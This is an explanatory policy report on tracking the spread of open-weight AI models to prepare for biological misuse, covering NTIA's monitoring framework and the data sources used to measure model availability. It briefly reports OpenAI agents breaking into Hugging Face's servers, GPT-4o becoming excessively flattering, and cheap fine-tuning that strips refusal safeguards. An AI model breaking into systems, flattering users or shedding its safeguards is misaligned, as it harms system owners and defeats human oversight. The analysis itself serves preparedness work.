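# Tracking the Spread of Advanced AI Models to Prepare for Biological Misuse

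## How AI models spread and why they cannot be recalled

An AI model proliferates when it spreads to more holders, either as a copied file or as an ability that reappears in another model. A model that helps a scientist plan an experiment may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and the number of people who could try depends partly on how many hold such a model and on what terms.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access through its own servers or approved hosts, as Anthropic does with Claude. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open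 if its weights are released, even if its maker withholds the code and training data and attaches conditions of use. This is a looser standard than "open source", which by the usual definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included such an account.

### What it takes to run a model

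A model's file size is its number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the sizes of Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, as 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits usually reduces quality somewhat, but it lets the model run on machines with less fast memory, where the weights must be loaded before the model can answer anything.

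Gemma 4 12B, a small model Google released in June 2026, needs 26.7 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision and 6.7 gigabytes at 4-bit, according to Google. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, reported that the company designed it for consumer laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. The developer and blogger Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, ran three sizes of Gemma 4 from the disk of his MacBook, with no internet connection, account key or bill. He found that they could handle routine programming jobs but often failed at ones that required precision.

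Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other extreme. Its specification page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one fragment of text. This saves computing but not memory, since the next fragment may need different weights. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the published files at 1,561 gigabytes. The instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3*, for a widely used program that runs such models, specify at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more, according to Hyperstack. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is just as large, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that being able to download it is far from being able to run it on a home machine.

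Renting hardware closes much of that gap. In July 2026 Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips, a type not on the official list, for $64 an hour, and had a working service eleven minutes after starting the software. This was a single run by a vendor that rents out chips, but even if the true price were several times higher, a small organisation could afford it for a week. The hardware requirement also tends to fall after release because outsiders keep compressing the files. For example, QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* compresses most of the model to 2.5 bits per weight, so it fits on one server with eight H200 chips.

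### Four routes of spread

Deliberate releases are the easiest to trace. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public library of models, in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported it the same day. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reported that the company's founder invited people to modify the model and run it on their own hardware. Anyone can see the date, the licence and the list of files, and Hugging Face can see the downloads. Copies made from a released model are harder to trace. NVIDIA (2026) published its own converted version of Kimi K3 on a separate page in August, and a copy that one person hands to another on a disk appears in no public record.

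A leak or theft is much harder to detect. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked to the public in March. The public learns of a leak like this because the file appears online. If a thief keeps the file private, any traces of the theft will be in the developer's network logs. Only the developer can read those logs, and it decides whom to tell.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. No weights leave the first developer's servers, and the new model has different weights, so comparing the two files would show little. The evidence is in the first developer's account records, which show unusually heavy or systematic questioning. Outsiders see only that the new model is suspiciously good, which does not prove that it was distilled.

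In independent catching-up, another laboratory trains its own model and later reaches the leading developer's level without any contact with that developer. The open-closed lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, which Mozilla put at roughly four months in September 2026. Once the weights are released, anyone with a good set of tests can observe the match. Before then, the laboratory knows, and its chip suppliers may too.

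In practice the routes mix. A laboratory may do most of the work itself and distil the rest, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much came from each. The difference matters for preventing the next transfer, because better network security does not stop distillation, and neither security nor account monitoring stops a competitor from developing the same ability independently. It hardly matters for estimating who could misuse a model today.

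### Why a release is final

If testers discover after launch that a model gives dangerous help, its developer can withdraw it only if the model is closed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

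A developer and the library hosting its model can together stop further downloads, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but they cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and those people can share them over peer-to-peer networks. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much less accessible when its hosts stop serving it. That probably deters casual users more than people determined to get the model.

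Safeguards also weaken once a model's weights are released. A company protects a closed model partly by training it to refuse harmful requests and partly by running filters on its servers that check questions and answers. Those filters are not part of the weights. When the French developer Mistral opened the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that teams hosting the model themselves must supply their own protection, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral also claimed that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three standard tests. Trained refusals remain in the released weights, but further training can remove them, and researchers at the US institute RAND found the removal trivial and cheap. Other users can then download the modified models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable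 to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under a common search term for models with their refusals removed, though this count is crude because one popular model can have many such derivatives.

Developers have one more durable option, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which this markedly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and a trial on gpt-oss in which it did not work. They also conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them expensive.

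By default, the developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how it is used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where such a model can run: on the user's own machine, on general-purpose rented computers, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. Specialist hosts know which models they serve and could cooperate in monitoring. A general cloud provider knows at least that a customer has rented a large block of chips, and Google Cloud offered support for Kimi K3 from the day of release. For now, the strongest open models are easier to monitor because they are so large that most users will have to rent computing power from a provider. A model running on a user's laptop leaves no such rental record.

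The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse because every question passes through its servers. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that users had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have taken any of those steps if the model had been running on the users' own hardware. Closed models are still not safe, because the developer has to notice the misuse first, and Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, cautions that people can get around their safeguards too.

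### Where a model might matter in a biological attack

An attacker must want to cause mass harm, acquire the knowledge, obtain materials, produce a working agent and release it. In an interview with RAND, Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step in this process and that there are technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

A language model helps mainly with knowledge. It can explain, plan and suggest why something has gone wrong, so it might also make production easier for people with little training. Guerra also asks whether a model could motivate somebody to cause harm. Biological AI models, which developers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences, help with design, which falls between knowledge and production. Neither kind supplies materials. Even with a perfect record of who holds which model, a government would therefore learn something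 about the second and fourth steps but nothing about who intends to take them.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving a model to one group and withholding it from another. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and books already allow. Researchers have to judge this risk rather than read it from a test result, because it also depends on how many people attempt misuse and whether the other steps involved stop them.

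Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with books and a search engine, 14 with a closed model that refuses dangerous questions, and 20 with an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. The open-weight model's uplift over search is 10 percentage points, and its advantage over the closed model is 6. The 6-point difference is the relevant one for judging whether opening the weights made things worse.

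Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to biological weapons and other kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found the research insufficient to determine how much risk open models added. The procedure is still current, but that finding is dated because models have improved a great deal since then.

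Once a capable open-weight model is released, it becomes part of what people already have, and the next model of similar strength adds almost nothing. A government that judged each release only against the last could therefore find every one acceptable while the total risk climbed. This is a reason to track the level of freely available ability over time as well as the increase from one model to the next.

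### Watching is a different policy from restricting

Restriction means trying to stop model weights from getting out, or to control who may use them. Monitoring for preparedness means accepting that models will spread and tracking which ones are available, what they can do and how fast that is changing, so that other defences are ready in time. The rules that Washington is considering for Chinese models include something close to each approach. According to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), Amazon's cloud customers worry that the government could block such models outright, which would be a restriction, or require companies to disclose that they use them, which would mostly provide information.

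A government may have good reasons to reject restrictions on open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 that acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in open weights but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need capable models too. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards of closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used open-weight models instead. Hospitals can also benefit. Infobae's *Google lanzó MedGemma 2, una IA médica abierta* (2026) explained that a hospital can run Google's MedGemma 2 on its own equipment, so patient data never leaves the building. The benefit for defence is disputed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter by doubting that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.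 But according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a national ban would in any case have done little to restrain the Chinese companies that lead the field.

Tracking the spread of models is still worthwhile even though they cannot be recalled. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four layers of defence against a pandemic-scale attack: controlling access to information, controlling materials (for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA), detecting misuse early, and being able to respond quickly and identify the attacker. Open weights weaken the first layer. The other three can still work, but they take time and money to build, and officials will struggle to decide how much of either to spend without knowing what the models anyone can now download are able to do. Monitoring does come too late to contain a particular model once its file is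 on thousands of disks.

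## The proposal to monitor first and restrict only on evidence

In July 2024 the US government published a plan for this kind of monitoring. The plan originated in Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies about AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden acknowledged that openly available model weights could greatly help innovation but also carried security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to study the matter, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, carried out the study.

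The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards.

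Biden dealt with biology separately in section 4.4 of the order. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people develop biological weapons, commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The order therefore covered both model weights and physical materials, but assigned them to different departments.

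### What NTIA concluded

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), compares three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

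NTIA reached this judgement because evidence was missing, and did not find that open models were safe. It considered only marginal risk, meaning the risk a new open model would add beyond what already released open models allowed. That added risk is hard to assess before release because researchers mostly study models that are already out. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. It also wrote that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with these weapons than the internet did. That assessment is now more than two years old and is weak evidence about current models.

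NTIA argued that immediate restrictions would slow research, including safety research, and cut off the evidence needed to decide whether restrictions made sense. It added that they would do little if other countries kept releasing similar models. It objected to a hands-off policy because the government would be less able to understand the risks as they developed. It also acknowledged that monitoring would cost the government a lot, would burden small companies in particular, and might expose trade secrets, and that officials who did it badly could spend the money without reducing the risk much.

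President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and told his advisers to review what agencies had done under it. A later order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy. NTIA's recommendations were advice, so there was no rule to repeal, and the new administration did not have to follow them. Some of the revoked order's tasks resemble ones in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the newer order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licences or approval before release.

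### Collect, compare, act

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the evidence crossed them. It organised this work around risk cases. Each risk case describes one way models could lead to harm and includes one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of responses that officials have considered in advance. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the risk it is used to predict. NTIA wanted a portfolio of these cases, including unlikely ones, because harm from open weights is hard to undo.

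Indicators can be technical or social. Officials might track whether AI agents can act on the outside world, how widely people have adopted a system, or how easily someone can buy a material that would be dangerous when combined with a model's advice. Tracking access to materials is useful for biology, where the danger can grow without any new model if a material becomes easier to get.

NTIA recommended collecting the evidence through audits and disclosure, which would be compulsory where appropriate and legally permitted. It paid special attention to closed models that were ahead of the best open ones. It expected the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test leading models before and after release. It also recommended funding research on how models affect people's behaviour, because testing a model alone cannot show what people will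 manage to do with it.

NTIA warned against judging a model's capabilities by its size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, yet only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. Some biological AI models have only hundreds of millions of weights. NTIA listed ten factors to consider instead, including the training data, the computing power used, the number of people with access and the results of tests on particular tasks.

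Crossing a threshold would oblige officials to consider a response, but NTIA thought they should intervene only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could then ban the distribution of a class of models, allow access only through hosted services, or order platforms to stop offering certain weights. They could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead restrict physical materials or access to sensitive datasets, which NTIA expected would often be the most effective approach.

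### The worked example in the appendix

NTIA included a "Monitoring Template" that applies the method to one risk case. In this case, models let more people make a weapon and let them work in smaller teams, which makes an attack by someone inside the country more likely. NTIA left out the risk of skilled scientists designing a more potent weapon, perhaps with a biological AI model.

The case has two indicators. The first is how much specialist education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The second is how hard the materials are to obtain, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. To measure these, subject-matter experts would test the strongest open and closed models, judge how much the models helped, and check whether they pointed to materials that were easier to buy.

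The grid below lists possible responses to each pair of readings. "Models" means restricting specific classes of model, covering both open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting particular materials. "Training" means tighter controls on customers who use a developer's service to further train its closed model on sensitive data, such as biological data.

| Where people can get the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
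|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or training |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

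Suppose the experts find that someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon with a language model and materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The suggested response is for officials to consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If they regulate the suppliers heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where the suggested response is to do nothing more. But if a hobbyist could make the weapon, the suggested response in the bottom row is still to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already regulated about as heavily as they can be.

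NTIA presented the grid to illustrate how officials might decide, and wanted specialists to write the actual thresholds. The grid does not account for timing. Experts might assess a closed model that only its developer holds and an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded the same way. Restricting the weights could work for the closed model but would mostly fail once thousands of people have copies.

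### The policymaking runway

NTIA separately recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time the open-closed lag gives a government to act. It recommended this because restrictions on open weights work best before the ability appears in an open model.

Closed models therefore give an early view of what open models will be able to do. If the best closed model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory task today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do so after the lag has passed. NTIA expected similar abilities to reach open models "within months or years". Testers need to test the closed model without its refusals and filters, since neither would stop a determined user of an open model. NTIA also suggested comparing how fast open and closed models were improving, which would give some warning that an open model was about to catch up.

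Commenters on NTIA's work in 2024 disagreed about how long open models would take to catch up with leading closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's. Stability AI, which makes open models, thought the lag was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. Mozilla's more recent figure, noted above, was roughly four months.

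The scheme can work only if the lag between closed and open-weight models is longer than testing and government action combined. In an illustrative case, the lag is 4 months, testing takes 1 month and government action takes 6. If a closed model reaches a dangerous ability on day zero, testing finishes at the end of month 1 and the government's restriction takes effect at the end of month 7. By then, an open-weight model has had the same ability for 3 months.

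The general rule is simple:

**warning needed = testing time + time to act − lag**

Here that is 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 months, so the trigger that starts the testing must come at least 3 months before the closed model reaches the dangerous ability. With the Center for AI Policy's lag of 18 months, the same government could wait until the closed model reached that ability and still finish 11 months early. With a lag of 6 months, it would finish a month late if it waited. A plan that was workable with the longer lags estimated in 2024 is therefore not workable with a lag of 4 months unless something else changes.

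An early trigger has to respond to a weaker ability than the one officials fear. Choosing that level requires a forecast of progress, although the scheme was meant to act on evidence. Suppose experts consider a score of 80 on some test dangerous, and the best closed models are gaining 5 points a month. A trigger meant to give three months' warning would be set at 65. If progress slows to 3 points a month, officials have five months instead of three and may have burdened developers sooner than necessary. If it speeds up to 10 points a month, they have six weeks and will be late again.

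Government access to models before release can provide part of the warning. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. If the same arrangement covered biological testing, and the lag ran from one public release to the next, 30 days of early access would cut the delay in the example from 3 months to 2, and 90 days would remove it if the government started testing at once.

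Delay weakens some responses more than others. A ban on releasing the weights is nearly useless 3 months after release, while better screening of DNA orders still protects people once it is in place, though they lack that protection until then. This is a good reason to prioritize the materials column of NTIA's grid over the models column when there is little time to act.

### Where the scheme could fail

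The scheme depends on people agreeing how to measure its thresholds. Two groups of experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it meets even a precise-sounding threshold, such as "a hobbyist could make this with the model's help." They cannot settle the question by having a hobbyist try to make a weapon, so they have to rely on safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. Officials who oppose a restriction can always argue that these tasks don't resemble the real work closely enough. Even an honest disagreement could use up months of the time available to prepare.

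An ability can also appear suddenly. The trigger at 65 points works only if models reach 65 some time before they reach 80. If a new training method takes the best closed model from 50 to 80 in a single release, officials have only the lag in which to prepare, and in the example the lag is 3 months too short. NTIA listed the fact that models sometimes perform tasks nobody trained them to do among its ten factors, but this does not give officials more time. Theft can leave them with even less, because a stolen closed model can reduce the lag to zero.

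NTIA said the United States did "not currently have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many of the risks from these models, and made building that capacity a significant part of its recommendation. It wanted the government to hire technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, and to get agencies to work together. The example allows 6 months for government action, which assumes that officials already have the authority and staff to act. If they first have to ask Congress for new powers, it will probably take longer.

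The indicators are still useful. A government that tracks the ability of closed models will know more about next year's open models, even if it never agrees on a threshold. But waiting for evidence before acting uses up the time left to prepare. Two papers published in 2026 respond to this problem in different ways.

### Acting before the signals are clear

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should act earlier. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned about extinction risks from AI. He asks how governments could keep the option of stopping advanced AI development if they later decided they needed to, a much larger aim than NTIA's.

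The argument against waiting is that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to act. A model's abilities are unknown before it is trained, and Barnett points out that tests often miss important abilities and that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Governments may therefore recognize that point only after passing it. Barnett recommends taking precautions before the evidence is clear because he considers early precautions a relatively small burden, whereas a dangerous release is permanent.

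At a minimum, Barnett wants to require developers to report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of computing hardware, with legal protection for employees who speak up. As further options, he suggests outside audits, staff interviews and permanent on-site inspectors modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He warns that without such measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

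Barnett's proposal overlaps with NTIA's more than their different aims suggest, since NTIA was also willing to compel disclosure. But NTIA wanted strong evidence of risk before the government restricted anything, while Barnett would have governments track chips and keep their production concentrated now, so that they could control training later. He reasons that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, which makes training far easier to detect than use.

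Barnett's case for reporting is stronger than his case for the wider programme. Even without an agreed threshold, reports are useful because they help officials start preparing sooner and decide what to test. But without a threshold for danger, it is hard to say how much precaution is enough or when a government could relax it. That makes his estimate that the early measures are cheap especially important, but he gives no figure. Domestic reporting would also miss foreign developers, so he recommends that governments track progress abroad and exchange information with rivals.

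### Preparing responses without a forecast

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from a similar doubt about prediction, but they recommend that governments spend less effort on deciding which AI crisis is most likely and more on working out what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. Defence planners and emergency agencies already work this way.

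Mengesha and colleagues' main example of the opposite approach is the UK's pandemic planning. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared for the wrong disease and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block collective action, as they have in climate negotiations. AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

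They start with a varied set of scenarios in four classes: AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For biology, they get eight combinations by varying whether someone intends the harm, whether the person is authorised to use the model, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. They then take a list of 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model's deployment or coordinating with other countries. For each one, they ask whether a given scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and what harm it might cause.

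Governments with different priorities can use the resulting table. A cautious government can pick the actions that help in the worst scenarios, and another can pick those that help in most scenarios without causing serious harm. In a pilot, domestic and international coordination ranked near the top under almost every selection rule. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments could start by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking their contacts with laboratories and suppliers, before agreeing on how likely any crisis is.

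The pilot was fairly encouraging for biology. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation was 38%, compared with 62% for loss of control, and fewer of the actions were indispensable. Public health and emergency agencies could apparently take on part of the work. These results deserve little weight for now, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 actions, no more than twice each, and supplied the ratings itself rather than asking a large panel of experts. The team also assumed a generally competent government, an assumption NTIA was unwilling to make about the US government.

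Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine when to act. It cannot replace indicators, but it can make a late indicator less harmful. In the example, the government needed 3 months of warning because it took 6 months to act. If officials had already chosen a lead agency, settled its legal powers and drafted the measures, they might act in 3 months instead. Testing and action would then take 4 months, the same as the lag. Mandatory reports of the kind Barnett wants could add a month or two at the start, which would leave some room if a test takes longer than planned or an open model arrives early.

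## What download counts, usage data and model family trees show

Officials can use several kinds of records to learn which models people can already run. Model libraries publish release pages and download counts, routing services publish traffic figures, researchers scan the internet for model servers, and companies sometimes tell investigators which models they use. These records measure different things, and none measures how many people might misuse a model.

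### Release pages

Each model's page on Hugging Face shows the upload date and, if the uploader entered it, the name of the parent model. This makes it easy to date the release of a strong open-weight model.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The library held 1.88 million models, but only 851,000 had at least 200 downloads. The other million or so accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. A monitoring team could ignore them and still see which models are popular, but a model that somebody altered for a harmful purpose might well be among them.

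The pages are also often incomplete. Hugging Face's records gave a size for only 23.6% of models, so Longpre and colleagues estimated most of the others from their file sizes. Developers have also become less open about training data. Models with disclosed training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. This is a particular problem for biology, because outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to have excluded dangerous material without seeing the training data.

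### What a download count measures

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed public count of language model downloads, covering about 1,500 of the leading open models. It counts any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download, whether from a person or a program. Hugging Face provided monthly figures for the largest developers up to July 2025, and since then Lambert and Brand have recorded every model's running total each day. By March 2026 the count had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times the 339 million of a year earlier.

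That does not mean six times as many people had models, because software teams often run automatic tests that download a model again each time. A team whose tests download a model 40 times a day adds 14,600 downloads in a year. Counts can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both errors. They also point out that cloud companies keep their own copies and that people download models from other libraries, such as ModelScope.

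Longpre and colleagues could correct for some of this because they had access to Hugging Face's internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day, so the testing team above would add no more than 365 a year. They also found that automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For instance, the program vLLM fetched a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own tests. They therefore counted only downloads from a model's first year in many of their figures. This measures popularity better but availability worse, because a model still works after its first year.

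Small models dominate the totals with or without these corrections. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models of Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The largest models are generally more capable, so a rising total may be very weak evidence of wider access to the abilities that worry biosecurity officials.

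Lambert and Brand partly solve this by comparing each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times their target downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. A government could use the same comparison to notice when a large model is spreading unusually fast. Popularity still matters less than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one copy and can get an unpopular model just as easily.

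### Traffic through routing services

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to companies that host models, and publishes how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model processes. Token counts are better evidence of use than downloads, because a model processes tokens only when somebody sends it a request. OpenRouter's counts leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machine or deals with a host directly.

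Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's token counts for the ten most used open models each month, so a model that slips to eleventh place disappears from the data. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero over the last year of that period, but people had not stopped using its Llama models, since about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face still came from them.

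Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided not to rely on it because it has a limited range of models and users and overrepresents models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Lambert and Brand consider their sources good enough because they all show similar trends. That agreement is useful, but it does not establish the level of adoption. Even the ranking of developers depends on the measure, with Qwen leading in downloads and DeepSeek in OpenRouter traffic.

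Estimates of the Chinese share of use vary widely. A House of Representatives investigation put the share at 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The journalists Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, put it at close to 60% of OpenRouter traffic in the summer of 2026.

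| Source | What the figure covers | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of new model, at most one per user per day | Year to August 2025 | 17% |
| Bot Mutiny, on the House report | Downloads from the leading open-model library | Year before the report | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | All requests for about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
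| Rogin and Frankel | All OpenRouter tokens, open and closed models | Summer 2026 | Close to 60% |
| Lambert and Brand | OpenRouter tokens, ten busiest open models | January 2026 | 73% |

The lowest figure is low partly because Longpre and colleagues' ranking credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. The most downloaded uploader of new models was LM Studio's community, an international group that repackages other people's work. If that group converts a Chinese model, the downloads no longer count as Chinese. The two OpenRouter figures differ because only one includes closed models, so both can be right. Rogin and Frankel described their 60% as nearly triple the January share, which would put January's share at a little over 20%. Lambert and Brand found 73% for the same month among the busiest open models.

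Where a model was made has little bearing on whether it could help with a biological weapon. But anyone tracking the spread of dangerous abilities will face the same choices about what to count and whom to credit, and has to keep those choices fixed from month to month so that a change of method isn't mistaken for a change in risk.

### Scanning for private servers

Some people who run models on their own hardware leave the server open to the internet, usually by accident. Researchers can find these servers by trying to connect to the same port at millions of internet addresses and recording which ones respond. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, uses port 11434 by default.

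*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found Ollama at 152,137 addresses in daily checks from February 2025 to February 2026. On an average day, only about 13,000 answered, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Some of this is real turnover, but some is probably the same machine returning under a new address, so the yearly total overstates the number of servers. More than 70% of the observations came from five countries or regions, and many of the addresses belonged to cloud and hosting companies, which could in principle identify the customer.

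A similar scan by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 hosts over 293 days, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Just 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. About half could run code or call other software, so a stranger who found one could do more with it than chat. SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, wrote in *Silent Brothers* that it ran the scan because such servers lack the central monitoring and abuse controls of hosted services.

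Scans therefore find machines that no download log or routing service would reveal, and a stranger can use a model on an exposed server without renting hardware or opening an account. Many owners seem inattentive. When Xu and colleagues followed servers with known security flaws, fewer than 3% were updated to the fixed version at the same address. But scans give a sample of careless owners. They miss every laptop and every server behind a firewall, and they would almost certainly miss anyone trying to hide. The scans also covered only one program, Ollama, while large models often run on others. A rise in the count could mean that more people are running models or only that more of them have misconfigured Ollama.

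### What three companies told Congress

Investigators can at least ask businesses which models they use. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the committees requested details of the Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had discussed with the models' developers. The committees added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry in July.

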